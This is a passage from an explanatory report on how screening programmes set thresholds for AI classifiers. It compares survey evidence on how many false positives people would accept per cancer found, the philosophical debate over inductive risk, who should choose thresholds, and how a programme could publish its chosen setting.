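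In shadow running, the new version scores the same images as the old one without influencing care, as Google's software did in London. Comparing the scores quickly shows how far they have moved, but it can't fully show whether the new version is better, because nobody recalls the women whom only the new version flags. Codlin and colleagues think tuberculosis programmes are unlikely to run two versions side by side. For programmes with little money, Chen and colleagues suggest a smaller package of a version log, a regular check on the number of referrals, occasional tests on a random sample of people, and agreed triggers for an investigation.

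Monitoring only totals, such as the number of referrals, can miss changes that cancel out. The two versions of Transpara gave a score of 10 to similar shares of women (10.1% and 10.7%) and to almost the same number of interval cancers (90 and 89). But with the newer version, 23 interval cancers moved up to a score of 10 and 24 dropped below it.

### Plans for change and the shortage of cancers

Kelly and colleagues want regulators to support monitoring with predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance which changes the manufacturer may make and how it must test them. A plan could cover thresholds by stating what triggers a reset, which data to use, and how many extra missed cases are acceptable for a given reduction in false positives. The London rule covered the first two but had no limit on missed cases.

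Such a limit would be hard to enforce, because cancers are rare. Suppose a programme wants an 80% chance of detecting a change with a conventional statistical test. It would need fewer than 200 women to detect a doubling in the share flagged, from 5% to 10%, but about 85 cancers to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. In the London deployment, screening found cancer in 73 of 9,266 women, and at that rate the programme would have to screen nearly 11,000 women to reach 85 cancers. A small service could therefore detect a rise in false alarms within days but take many months to detect a doubling of missed cancers. Even then, its count would leave out any cancers that nobody had found. Checking each machine or each ethnic group separately would take much longer.

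It would help to pool data nationally for setting thresholds, as the Aberdeen researchers propose. But it takes years of follow-up to establish which women were healthy, and by then many clinics will have newer machines. In Aberdeen, the data from after the machines' update included so few cancers that the researchers had to find 35 more before the vendor could set a stable threshold.

De Vries and colleagues suggest using realistic breast phantoms, which are artificial breasts that staff can X-ray before and after a software update. Phantoms could reveal a shift in scores before the updated software reads any woman's images. They would be weaker evidence of whether the software still ranks real tumours above healthy tissue, because they contain only the abnormalities their makers thought to include.

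## What patients, families and clinicians say they would trade

Screening programmes rarely state how many false positives they would accept for each extra cancer found, so researchers have asked patients, the public and clinicians. Their answers range from about 20 to more than 4,000, and some of that variation comes from how the researchers worded the question.

### Asking for a number

In *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000) surveyed 479 American women by post. They asked how many false positives the women would accept for each life that mammography saved, and found that 63% would tolerate 500 or more and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. The researchers estimated that the actual number was between 30 and 200.

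These figures are false positives per life saved, but choosing a threshold means trading false positives against cancers found. Schwartz and colleagues assumed that screening 1,000 women for 12 years saves 2 to 6 lives. At the English detection rate of 9 per 1,000, four screens in that time would find about 36 cancers, or 6 to 18 for each life saved. If we assume about 10 cancers found per life saved, 500 false positives per life saved is equivalent to 50 per cancer found.

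The two units are easy to mix up. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) cites the American survey as showing that women would accept 500 false positives to avoid one missed cancer, which makes the women look about ten times as tolerant of false positives as they were.

Boone and colleagues' own study did ask about cancers found. It concerned CT colonography, a bowel scan that looks for cancer and polyps (growths that can turn into cancer). In the analysis, 72 patients and 50 professionals (radiographers, doctors and nurses) chose between a standard scan and an enhanced one that would find one more cancer per 5,000 people but produce up to 4,250 extra false positives, a number that varied between questions. Each false positive would lead to an unnecessary colonoscopy, and the researchers told participants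 that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. The table shows the median number of extra false positives each group would accept.

| | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Per extra cancer found | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Per extra person with polyps found | 22 | 6 |

The patients' 4,250 was the highest number offered, and 27 of the 72 refused to give up the extra sensitivity on any terms. Taken literally, their answer means accepting eight or nine perforated bowels to find one more cancer. It also means that they should prefer going straight to colonoscopy over having the scan. Sending all 5,000 people to colonoscopy would produce about 3,200 extra false positives for each cancer that the standard scan would have missed, which is fewer than the 4,250 they accepted. The professionals' 1,250 doesn't lead to that conclusion because it is below 3,200.

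Van den Bruel, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *People's willingness to accept overdetection in cancer screening*, asked 1,000 UK adults about overdiagnosis. In their scenarios, screening 1,000 people prevented either one death or five. Depending on the cancer and the scenario, the median respondent would accept between 113 and 313 overdiagnosed people per 1,000, although only 50 in 1,000 would get the cancer. For breast screening, women accepted 150 overdiagnosed people when screening prevented one death and 314 when it prevented five, or about 63 per death. There is no obvious reason to accept less than half as much overdiagnosis per death prevented when screening prevents more deaths, so many respondents may have just picked a number that felt large.

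### How choices become an exchange rate

In a discrete choice experiment, nobody has to name a number. Researchers describe hypothetical tests by a few features, such as deaths and false positives, and ask people to choose one test or no screening. A statistical model then finds the weights that best predict the choices. Each test gets a score, which is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and the chance that someone chooses test X over test Y depends on the gap between the scores:

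$$P(X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_X - \text{score}_Y)}}$$

*Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (Hall, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 250 women in England and Wales, who each made 12 choices. The average weight was −0.14 for a death and −0.00068 for a false positive, with both counted per 10,000 women screened over ten years.

Suppose test X leaves 20 deaths and test Y leaves 30, and Y produces 1,000 false positives. If the tests are otherwise the same, the weights predict these choices for an average woman:

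| False positives with X | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 51% |
| 4,000 | 34% |

At 3,000 false positives, she is almost indifferent between X and Y. X then has 2,000 more false positives than Y and 10 fewer deaths, or 200 extra false positives per death avoided. Dividing one weight by the other gives the exact figure, which Hall and colleagues report as 205. They had told the women that about 3% of false positives would lead to unnecessary surgery, so the women would accept about six unnecessary operations per death avoided.

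*Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,018 UK adults about screening for an unnamed cancer. The published weights imply that respondents would accept roughly 130 to 155 false positives for each death prevented.

Both experiments also included missed cancers as a separate feature. Hall and colleagues' respondents weighted one missed cancer the same as 79 false positives, while Dennison and colleagues' weighted it the same as about 10 to 13. These figures exclude any resulting deaths, which the test descriptions listed separately. Finding one more cancer avoids one missed cancer and, on the earlier assumption, a tenth of a death. Together, these are worth about 100 false positives in Hall and colleagues' ovarian study and between 22 and 28 in Dennison and colleagues' study.

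### Choosing between AI systems

In a University of Washington doctoral thesis, *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility*, Hendrix (2020) asked 91 American primary care doctors and nurse practitioners to make 15 choices, each between two hypothetical AI systems for reading mammograms and a radiologist working alone. Raising an AI's sensitivity from 85% to 94% added 2.68 to its score, while raising its specificity by the same amount added 1.68. A point of sensitivity was therefore worth about 1.6 points of specificity. If 0.8% of women have cancer, these clinicians would accept about 200 false positives for each extra cancer found.

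The clinicians may not have intended a rate near 200. The survey gave both errors as percentages, and weighting one percentage point of each equally gives a rate of 124 at this prevalence, as the Youden index does. The sample is also weak, since only 22 of the 91 answered a mailed invitation and the rest came through other participants.

The clinicians were about as willing to recommend an AI that cleared likely negatives by itself as one with a radiologist checking every reading. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 802 Australian women, who felt differently. They would accept an AI in place of one of the two radiologists if their results arrived 10 days sooner. For an AI that cleared the lowest-risk mammograms alone, they wanted results 21 days sooner, which is impossible because the usual wait is two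 weeks.

To keep the task simple, Pearce and colleagues described each AI's performance with a single feature, such as "more accurate than 85% of radiologists". A programme therefore can't use their results to estimate how many false positives women would accept to avoid a missed cancer. The results also suggest that the AI's role could affect attendance, and so how many cancers a programme finds, whatever the threshold. Among women who had been to screening before, predicted attendance was 5.3% lower if AI replaced one radiologist than if it assisted both.

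In *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?* (Popic, Marinovich and colleagues, 2025), 40 Australian women watched three videos about AI and screening, then joined 90-minute group discussions. They disagreed about whether false positives or missed cancers were worse. Those more anxious to avoid false positives tended to favour using AI to replace one radiologist or to clear low-risk mammograms. Some liked the second option because the programme could adjust the threshold so that the AI alone read only very low-risk images. The study suggests that women who have had the choice explained to them do not all put missed cancers first, but it didn't measure how many false positives they would accept to avoid one missed cancer.

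### Problems with the answers

The range of answers a survey offers can greatly change the result. Van den Bruel and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which the median respondent would accept one overdiagnosed person per life saved, compared with well over 100 in their own one-death scenario. The earlier survey offered seven answers, mostly low and none above 100 per 1,000 people screened, while theirs allowed any number up to 1,000. In the bowel study, 47 people at first accepted even the highest number of false positives to find one extra cancer, but 16 of them changed their minds after the researchers reminded them of the harms.

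A survey question can also establish only a lower limit on how many false positives people would accept. The *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* reports that over 60% of women in a European study would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. That is fewer than 7 false positives per cancer detected, but these women might have accepted many more.

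Answers about overdiagnosis are even less reliable, because few people have heard of it. In the American survey, 7% of women knew that some breast cancers grow too slowly to ever affect a woman's health. In the 2015 UK survey, 29% had heard of overdiagnosis. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review for the Canadian task force on preventive care, describes a survey of 803 Dutch and Australian women in which at least half would always attend screening even if it overdiagnosed six women for each death it prevented. Only a third of them could identify the correct definition of overdiagnosis.

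Estimates of how many overdiagnosed people respondents would accept per death prevented are 2.4 from Hall and colleagues, about 25 to 45 from Dennison and colleagues' weights, and 63 to 150 from the women asked about breast screening. Nobody should base a threshold on numbers that differ so much. The subject does seem to matter to people once they understand it. After reading a short explanation of in situ breast cancer, which may never spread, 60% of Schwartz and colleagues' respondents wanted to take it into account when deciding about screening. Only 38% wanted to take false positives into account. (When Dennison and colleagues were designing their survey, their public advisers recommended leaving out the harms of screening altogether. The researchers kept them in.)

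Most respondents are healthy people imagining an illness. Schwartz and colleagues excluded women who had had breast cancer, Boone and colleagues excluded patients who had had bowel cancer, and Popic and colleagues also excluded women with a close relative or friend who had had breast cancer. One reason to exclude these people is that the experience changes how they see screening, but the studies then include hardly anyone who knows what a missed cancer is like.

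The surveys include people who have had false positives, and the experience seems to change their answers very little. Among 76 American women who had undergone a biopsy but did not have cancer, 39% would accept at least 10,000 false positives per life saved, about the same as in the whole sample. Schwartz and colleagues take this as evidence that women consider false positives worth the reassurance that follows. But in the American attendance records, women returned less often after a false positive that led to a biopsy recommendation. None of these studies asked the same women before and after a false positive, so it is unclear whether the experience changed their minds or whether those it upset most were less likely to reply.

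Averages also hide how much people disagree. In each of Van den Bruel and colleagues' scenarios, 4% to 7% of respondents would accept no overdiagnosis, and 7% to 14% would accept it for everyone screened. Dennison and colleagues found that about two-thirds of respondents wanted screening almost regardless of its harms, and the model predicted that most of this group would choose screening even if it had no benefits. Only about a quarter weighed benefits against harms. An exchange rate of 25 may therefore describe hardly anyone, because it averages people who would accept nearly any number with people who would accept few.

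### Stated rates and actual thresholds

The Dutch study *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) estimated what would happen if each radiologist flagged more women or fewer. It had 21 radiologists rate how suspicious each mammogram looked during their normal work, for about 40,000 readings. Flagging an extra 0.5% of women would find 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, with about 35 false positives for each extra cancer found. Flagging 0.5% fewer would miss 0.27 more cancers per 1,000 and avoid about 18 false positives for each extra cancer missed. The radiologists' current threshold therefore suits someone who would accept at most between 18 and 35 false positives to find one more cancer.

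The table converts all of these rates to probability thresholds, using the rule that the threshold is 1/(1 + R).

| | False positives per extra case | Probability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **What people say** | | |
| Patients, bowel scan | 4,250 or more | 0.02% or lower |
| Professionals, bowel scan | 1,250 | 0.08% |
| Primary care clinicians, mammography AI | 200 | 0.5% |
| Women, ovarian test | 100 | 1% |
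| American women, mammography (median) | 50 or more | 2% or lower |
| UK adults, unnamed cancer | 22 to 28 | About 4% |
| **What programmes do** | | |
| American mammography | 162 | 0.6% |
| European mammography | 111 | 0.9% |
| Tuberculosis screening in Manila | 29 to 56 | 2% to 3% |
| Dutch mammography | 18 to 35 | 3% to 5% |

Fan and colleagues inferred the American and European mammography figures from radiologists' behaviour. The Dutch figure is much lower, perhaps because Dutch radiologists recall so few women that mammograms just below their threshold are still fairly suspicious.

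Patients in the bowel study would tolerate far more false positives than any of these programmes allow. The other results don't show a consistent gap. The ovarian study's rate is close to the European one, and the UK adults' rate falls within the Dutch range. The bowel study asked people to weigh false positives only against extra cancers found. When people also had to consider deaths, missed cancers and overdiagnosis, their answers were closer to current practice. These comparisons are rough, because the cancers differ and several of the conversions assume that screening finds 10 cancers for each life it saves.

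Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that Dutch radiologists already work at about the best point on the curve of cancers found against women flagged, because the curve begins to flatten there. But the shape of the curve doesn't show how much finding a cancer is worth. A woman who would accept 50 false positives per cancer found should want the Dutch programme to recall more women, since doing so would add only about 35 false positives for each extra cancer found. The researchers cite American studies that put the best recall rate at 7% to 9%, or even 12% to 14%, compared with 2.3% in their own data.

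People who have no survey to draw on tend to assume that a missed case is worth fewer false positives than surveys suggest. *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence and store-and-forward diabetic retinopathy screening*, a 2026 review of screening for eye disease in people with diabetes, tests the assumptions that a missed case is 10 or 20 times as bad as a false positive, which correspond to thresholds of about 9% and 5%.

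### Why patients might accept more

The gap in bowel screening may exist because programmes put their budgets ahead of patients' wishes. Costs do influence how planners judge a screener. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (2026) found that specificity affected the cost-effectiveness of AI screening more than anything else, because false positives lead to so many further tests. The teams in London and Manila also raised their thresholds after looking at workload, without asking the people they screened. But patient and public representatives helped set the EDITH trial's recall limit, which is much stricter than the survey answers suggest.

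The other explanation is that respondents do not see the harms to other people. The bowel study described the risks of a colonoscopy to the person having it, but not who would go without one. At the study's prevalence, 4,250 colonoscopies would find about eight cancers among unscreened people, compared with one among people the enhanced scan had wrongly flagged. If colonoscopies were scarce, even a programme that aimed only to find cancer would therefore reject the patients' exchange rate.

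This makes the second explanation more convincing for the bowel result. The case is less clear for mammography, where the stated and actual rates are closer together. Researchers could test the explanation by telling a random half of respondents how much longer patients with symptoms would wait if screening produced more false positives. If their answers were much lower than the other half's, concern for other patients would explain part of the gap. The Australian AI survey didn't test this, because the waiting time it included was for the respondent's own results.

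### Where clinicians and patients differ

In the bowel study, patients accepted more than three times as many false positives as professionals, for both cancer and polyps. Boone and colleagues suggest that professionals better understand what follows a positive test. Professionals also see the queue for colonoscopies, although the researchers did not ask whether that influenced them. The patients were also older and poorer, so being a patient may not fully explain the difference.

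In *Preferences of Pregnant Women and Healthcare Professionals on First‐Trimester Ultrasound Screening* (2026), pregnant women gave sensitivity and the false-positive rate almost equal importance, while for doctors and primary care professionals sensitivity was about 15% more important. A false alarm about a wanted pregnancy may seem worse to the woman than to her doctor. Clinicians therefore can't assume that patients always want the more sensitive test.

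There is too little evidence on AI to compare clinicians' views with those of patients. American clinicians seemed comfortable with an AI that clears low-risk mammograms on its own, and Australian women did not, but the two surveys were done about five years apart in different health systems and described the AI differently.

There is even less evidence on what families would trade. The interviews about autism tools and tuberculosis screening did not establish how many false positives people would accept to avoid one missed case, so a programme in either field would have to collect that data itself if it wanted to base its threshold on families' or patients' preferences. A figure from cancer screening would be a poor substitute, because a false positive there can lead to a colonoscopy, whereas in tuberculosis screening it can lead to a sputum test.

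## Who should set the threshold

Somebody has to choose the threshold, because stated exchange rates differ too much for a programme to take it straight from a survey. Developers may feel that the choice isn't theirs because they only supply the science. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can leave such choices to others.

### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, uses it to argue that science cannot be free of values:

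1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
4. Making value judgements is therefore part of a scientist's job.

Rudner points out that we want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas adds that emergency departments accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and that courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) applies the argument to classifiers that sort people into two groups, such as those with and without cancer.

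Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. Suppose tests on a sample make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but too low for vaccinating children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe cannot serve both the vet and the doctor, and applying the stricter standard to both uses would be wrong for the monkeys. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report the probability and let the vet and the doctor each decide.

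Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argues that saying the probability is 3% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 3%, which again requires judging that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answers that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considers this one of the weightiest objections to his view. Douglas thinks the objection succeeds, and that estimating uncertainty only moves the value judgement somewhere harder to see. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also defends Rudner's conclusion, for practical reasons concerning how advisers have to communicate their results.

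Douglas finds value judgements in the data too. Researchers in the 1970s gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers. Over the next 14 years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different counts of rats with liver cancer. Counting doubtful slides as cancer could lead to needless regulation of dioxin, and ignoring them could leave people exposed to it. Pathologists who label tissue samples for a cancer classifier face the same problem.

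A developer who reports a probability still makes value judgements, for example in choosing the label. But others can then decide how many false positives to accept for each case found, which is a major advantage. If someone has a 2.6% chance of disease, a committee that accepts 50 false positives per case can flag her, while one that accepts 30 can decide not to.

Software that outputs only "recall" or "no recall" prevents its users from setting the threshold themselves. Its maker is like a scientist who declares a vaccine safe without knowing who will get it. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) uses invented numbers from breast imaging to show how much information a label alone can omit. In its example, software estimates a 70% chance that a radiologist would call a lesion "probably benign" and a 30% chance that she would call it mildly suspicious. If 1% of lesions in the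 first category and 6% in the second are cancer, this lesion has a 2.5% chance of being cancer. That is above the official ceiling of about 2% for "probably benign" lesions, but a doctor who sees only that label would assume 1%.

Douglas argues that scientists have the same duty as anyone else to think about the harm their mistakes could do, and that the drawbacks of handing this duty to outsiders would outweigh the benefits. This is convincing for the many small judgements inside a study, which outsiders can hardly follow. A threshold is easier to hand over, because a committee can choose it from a table of the cases found and false positives at each threshold, without knowing how the classifier works. Inductive risk means that somebody has to make a value judgement about the threshold, but not that it should be the developer.

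### Six ways to use a score

Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a commentary in Nature Medicine that compares six pathways for breast screening. In it, the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors argue that the threshold should depend on the patient. Patients disagree about how bad each error is, so any threshold built into the software will conflict with some patients' values. Creel and her co-authors suggest a short questionnaire before the scan, covering attitudes to false alarms, missed disease and unnecessary treatment. The answers would form the patient's risk-value profile.

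| Pathway | What the software produces | Who decides on recall | Uses the patient's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A probability | A clinician who has the patient's profile | Yes |
| B | Advice tailored to the profile | A clinician, who can overrule it | Yes |
| C | A probability | A clinician without the profile | No |
| D | Advice based on a fixed threshold | A clinician, who can overrule it | No |
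| E | A decision based on a fixed threshold | Nobody checks it | No |
| F | A decision tailored to the profile | Nobody checks it | Yes |

Creel and her co-authors favour research on A and B. F uses the patient's values, but they have doubts about it because patients want a human involved. Stanford HAI reports that patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected approaches that left the doctor out. Most current uses of AI in breast screening resemble C or D. Dismissing low-risk mammograms without a human reading is E.

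The commentary acknowledges several difficulties. The wording of a questionnaire can change the answers, and someone who usually dislikes false alarms may want to be cautious on a particular occasion. Many people have never heard of overdiagnosis, and some have no preference at all, so the software still needs a default. A single probability can also look more precise than it is if the training data were limited or unrepresentative. Clinicians may be unwilling or unprepared to use the profiles.

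The numbers in Stanford HAI's account would not work for screening. It suggests a threshold of 90% or higher for a patient who is averse to treatment. Under the cost rule, a 90% threshold suits someone who thinks a false positive is nine times as bad as a missed cancer, and a screening programme that used it would recall hardly anyone. Realistic thresholds for screening are within a few percentage points of zero, where most people find it hard to tell one probability from another.

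Showing clinicians a probability may also merely replace the developer's values with the clinicians' own. In *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025), 200 English GPs read nine descriptions of patients with possible bowel cancer. The GPs said how likely they were to refer each patient urgently, saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk, and could then change their answer. They kept their original answer 75% of the time. GPs who saw more benefit to patients in referral, or who thought missing a cancer was much worse than referring too many people, were more likely to refer. The researchers found no evidence that seeing the estimate reduced the influence of these views.

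The same GPs were asked how many people without cancer they would refer to find one cancer. The median answer was 33, but 17% said 90 or more. The patients were hypothetical and had symptoms, and the number a GP gave did not predict that GP's referrals. Still, two patients with the same risk and the same values could get different advice because they have different doctors. Pathway A avoids this only if clinicians follow the profile.

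### Personal thresholds in a mass programme

Personal thresholds are harder to arrange when a programme screens millions of people. One obstacle is that many scores are not calibrated probabilities, and even a score calibrated in one place can be wrong in another. In Humpherys and Jones' example, the software comes from a place where the benign category is nine times as common as the suspicious one. At a clinic where it is only 1.5 times as common, the same image's chance of being "probably benign" should be 28% instead of 70%, and the cancer risk rises from 2.5% to 4.6%. Without a correction, a patient who had asked for a 3% threshold would get the wrong advice.

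A programme can offer two or three settings and describe each with local counts, so that people can choose without knowing their probability of disease. In the running example, a woman could choose between a setting that finds 90% of cases and flags 6% of healthy people, and one that finds 80% and flags 3%.

A more serious obstacle is that everyone shares a limited number of appointments. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people at threshold B and has exactly the 3,616 appointments it needs. A random tenth of the population asks for the lower threshold A. They need 306 more appointments, and 8 more cases are found among them, but the programme has to raise the threshold slightly for everyone else to free those appointments. The people who lose appointments all have higher scores than the people who gain them. If 5% of those who lose appointments have the disease (an invented figure), the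 programme misses 15 cases in order to find the additional 8.

Asking for a higher threshold frees appointments, whereas asking for a lower one uses more of them. A programme could therefore set a default and let anyone choose a higher threshold, but offer a lower one only when it has appointments to spare. This would disappoint the most cautious people, of whom there may be many, but it would stop them from taking tests away from people at higher risk. The policy suits screening for cancer better than screening for tuberculosis, because tuberculosis is infectious and someone who chooses a higher threshold also puts other people at risk.

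Consulting everyone also takes time. Ten minutes with each of the 2.15 million women the English breast programme screens in a year would take roughly 360,000 hours, the work of more than 200 full-time staff for a year. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* recommends asking every patient in principle, but describes this as impractical where most people would settle on similar thresholds. Surveys suggest people's thresholds for screening are not similar.

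The programme could ask fewer people by waiting for the scores. The choice between A and B doesn't affect the 97% of people who score above both thresholds or below both. Talking to the other 3% would take about 11,000 hours, the work of six or seven staff. But telling a woman that her mammogram is borderline and that she may choose whether to have more tests already causes much of the worry of a false alarm. Asking beforehand is kinder but more expensive, though a questionnaire would cost less than a conversation.

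Unequal understanding could also widen gaps between groups. If people could freely choose lower thresholds, those who found the questionnaire easy might get more than their share of the appointments. Allowing only higher thresholds would prevent that, but someone who misread the question could raise her threshold and so have a cancer missed. A programme would need to check that people had understood the question before acting on their choice, and to compare how often different groups opted out.

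Many people would probably never change the setting, so even a programme with personal thresholds has to decide who chooses the default.

### The candidates

| Candidate | What it does now | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Defines the score scale and supplies default thresholds | Knows the software | Has a commercial interest and sees few of the consequences |
| Hospital or local service | Adjusts thresholds, often in response to workload | Knows its machines and staff | Has too few cases to measure missed disease |
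| National programme | Decides whom to invite and what follows a positive result | Can count missed cases and false positives | May protect its own budget or reputation |
| Regulator | Checks the evidence for a product | Can demand disclosure | Neither provides nor pays for follow-up tests |
| Citizens' panel | Rarely has a formal role | Can speak for people who bear the errors | Is small and may not represent everyone |
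| Individual | Accepts or declines the invitation and any follow-up | Knows her own values | Cannot see the effect on other patients |

Vendors seem to have more control over thresholds than most people want them to have. In tuberculosis screening, for example, a programme may have to ask the manufacturer to change the classifier's threshold. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians about AI that prescribes drugs and hands a case to a human when its confidence falls below a threshold. Only 5.3% thought AI companies should have the main responsibility for setting that threshold. Another 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body representing several groups, but no single option had a majority. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and prescribing differs from screening.

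Regulators mostly judge whether a product is accurate enough at the threshold its maker proposes. The FDA approved IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for the eye disease retinopathy. According to *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), the trial counted as a success if sensitivity exceeded 75% and specificity exceeded 77.5%. If 10% of people screened had the disease, software that barely passed would find 75 cases per 1,000 people, miss 25 and wrongly flag about 200 others. Such targets rule out poor products but let the maker choose any threshold that meets them. The FDA also does not regulate the practice of medicine, as LaRocco and colleagues note, so it is poorly placed to say how many follow-up tests a clinic should provide.

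National bodies sometimes state a threshold. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends urgent referral when a patient's symptoms indicate at least a 3% risk of cancer. Among patients at exactly 3%, about 32 without cancer are referred for each one who has it. Because the number is public, anyone can dispute it. Most screening programmes have no similar published threshold for AI scores. WHO tells tuberculosis programmes to choose their own, while the UK's national screening committee expects a test to have an agreed cut-off before it will recommend screening.

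**Citizens' panels** could give people time to understand the question, which a survey seldom does. Yu and colleagues describe the nominal group technique, in which participants write down their preferences alone, share and discuss them, and then vote. Writing first makes it harder for one confident speaker to sway the group. Yu and colleagues also warn that voting methods have limitations. A panel would be most useful if it chose between real options such as A and B after hearing from people who had lived through a false alarm or a missed cancer.

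Insurers can set their own threshold by refusing to pay for follow-up. Humpherys and Jones describe a hypothetical patient with chest pain whose most likely diagnosis is acid reflux but who has a 5.6% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. An insurer that covers a scan when that risk is at least 2% would approve it if it saw the probabilities, but could refuse it if it saw only the diagnosis code for reflux. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans within America's public insurance scheme for older people, coverage decisions must be based on the individual's circumstances, and algorithms may assist with those decisions but not replace them.

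It seems best to divide the work. A national programme is best placed to set the exchange rate between missed cases and false positives, because it can assess the consequences of both more fully than the other parties can, and a citizens' panel could advise it. Local services could then find the threshold score that achieves that rate on their own machines. The vendor would have to make the threshold adjustable, and the regulator would check that the software performs as claimed across the range of settings. Where no strong national programme exists, as in many tuberculosis projects, the funder and the project team would have to set the rate together, preferably with people from the area they screen.

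### Calculating thresholds from a stated objective

A programme can also state what it wants to achieve and calculate the thresholds from that goal. *An optimization framework to guide the choice of thresholds* (Brentnall, Atakpa and colleagues, 2023) does this for the English breast screening programme, using Mirai, an AI model that estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. The thresholds determine how soon she is invited again, rather than whether she is recalled now.

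The objective is to have as few advanced cancers as possible, meaning cancers that have spread to the lymph nodes, without doing more screens than today. The researchers divide women into 100 groups by risk. Let x_kj be the share of group k that is screened at interval j, p_kj the chance of an advanced cancer for those women, and h_j the number of screens each has in six years. The problem is then a linear programme, which standard software can solve:

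$$\min \sum_k \sum_j x_{kj}\,p_{kj} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{kj} = 1 \text{ for each } k, \quad \sum_k \sum_j h_j\,x_{kj} \le H$$

H is the limit on screens, with each share between 0 and 1. The current three-year interval means two screens per woman in six years, so H is 200 for the 100 groups. The chance of an advanced cancer is the woman's risk of any breast cancer multiplied by the share of cancers that would be advanced. That share rises with the gap between screens, because 53% of interval cancers have spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 22% of those found by screening. With gaps of one, three or four years to choose from, the solution is:

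| Risk of breast cancer in three years | Share of women | Time between screens | Share of cancers that would be advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.06% or more | 4% | 1 year | 26% |
| 1.56% to 5.06% | 64% | 3 years | 32% |
| Below 1.56% | 32% | 4 years | 34% |

The model predicts about 18 fewer advanced cancers for every 1,000 that occur now. Under other assumptions, the reduction ranged from about 5 to 31 per 1,000, but the best thresholds stayed the same. Which women get which interval also doesn't depend on Mirai's absolute risk estimates being right. If Mirai doubled every woman's estimated risk, the percentages marking the boundaries would double, but the same groups would get the same intervals.

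The gain is small and so far only theoretical. To achieve it, the lowest-risk third would wait an extra year and have slightly more of their cancers found late. This is an acceptable trade under the objective, which gives an advanced cancer the same weight whoever has it. The objective leaves out false positives and unnecessary biopsies, as Brentnall and colleagues acknowledge. With the total number of screens fixed, the total number of false positives might change little, but more of them would occur among the 4% of women who have six screens in six years instead of two.

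Someone who dislikes the result can say which part of the problem they would change, such as adding a penalty for each false positive, counting deaths instead of advanced cancers, or raising H. Such specific criticism is much harder when a team adjusts the threshold until the workload looks acceptable. Solving the problem at several values of H also shows how many advanced cancers extra screens would prevent, which a finance ministry needs to know when it sets the limit.

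### Value labels and a public record

Values In the Model proposes labelling clinical AI tools with the values built into them. Testers would give a tool many cases in which values conflict, such as when a patient doesn't want the treatment most likely to work. The label would show whether the tool's answers were closer to those of patients, clinicians or insurers. Such testing makes sense for chatbots, because no setting shows their priorities. A screening classifier's main trade-off is easier to state, because one can calculate it from counts of its correct and incorrect results.

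The exchange rate depends on how common the disease is, so the vendor cannot state a single figure that applies everywhere. The programme therefore has to publish the figure for its own population.

*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a 2026 article on AI in women's health, proposes that such a record list the threshold with the action taken above and below it, the acceptable number of each type of error, how often the test is repeated, and whether the action is reversible. It also recommends that clinics record and study every case in which a clinician overrules the software. McCradden and colleagues would include the limits within which the tool works, its performance in different groups, and a plan for monitoring it. Humpherys and Jones ask developers to state what each output means and which population's prevalence it assumes.

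A published decision for the programme that screens 100,000 people could look like this. All entries except the counts for A and B are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What counts as a case | Invasive cancer diagnosed within three years (in situ cancers reported separately) |
| Action | At or above the threshold, more X-rays within three weeks; below it, another invitation in three years |
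| Exchange rate | Up to 30 extra false positives per extra case |
| Who chose it | The national screening committee, after advice from a citizens' panel; two members wanted a rate of 50 |
| Setting | Threshold B, with the software version and X-ray machines listed |
| Expected results | 640 cases found, 160 missed, 2,976 false positives |
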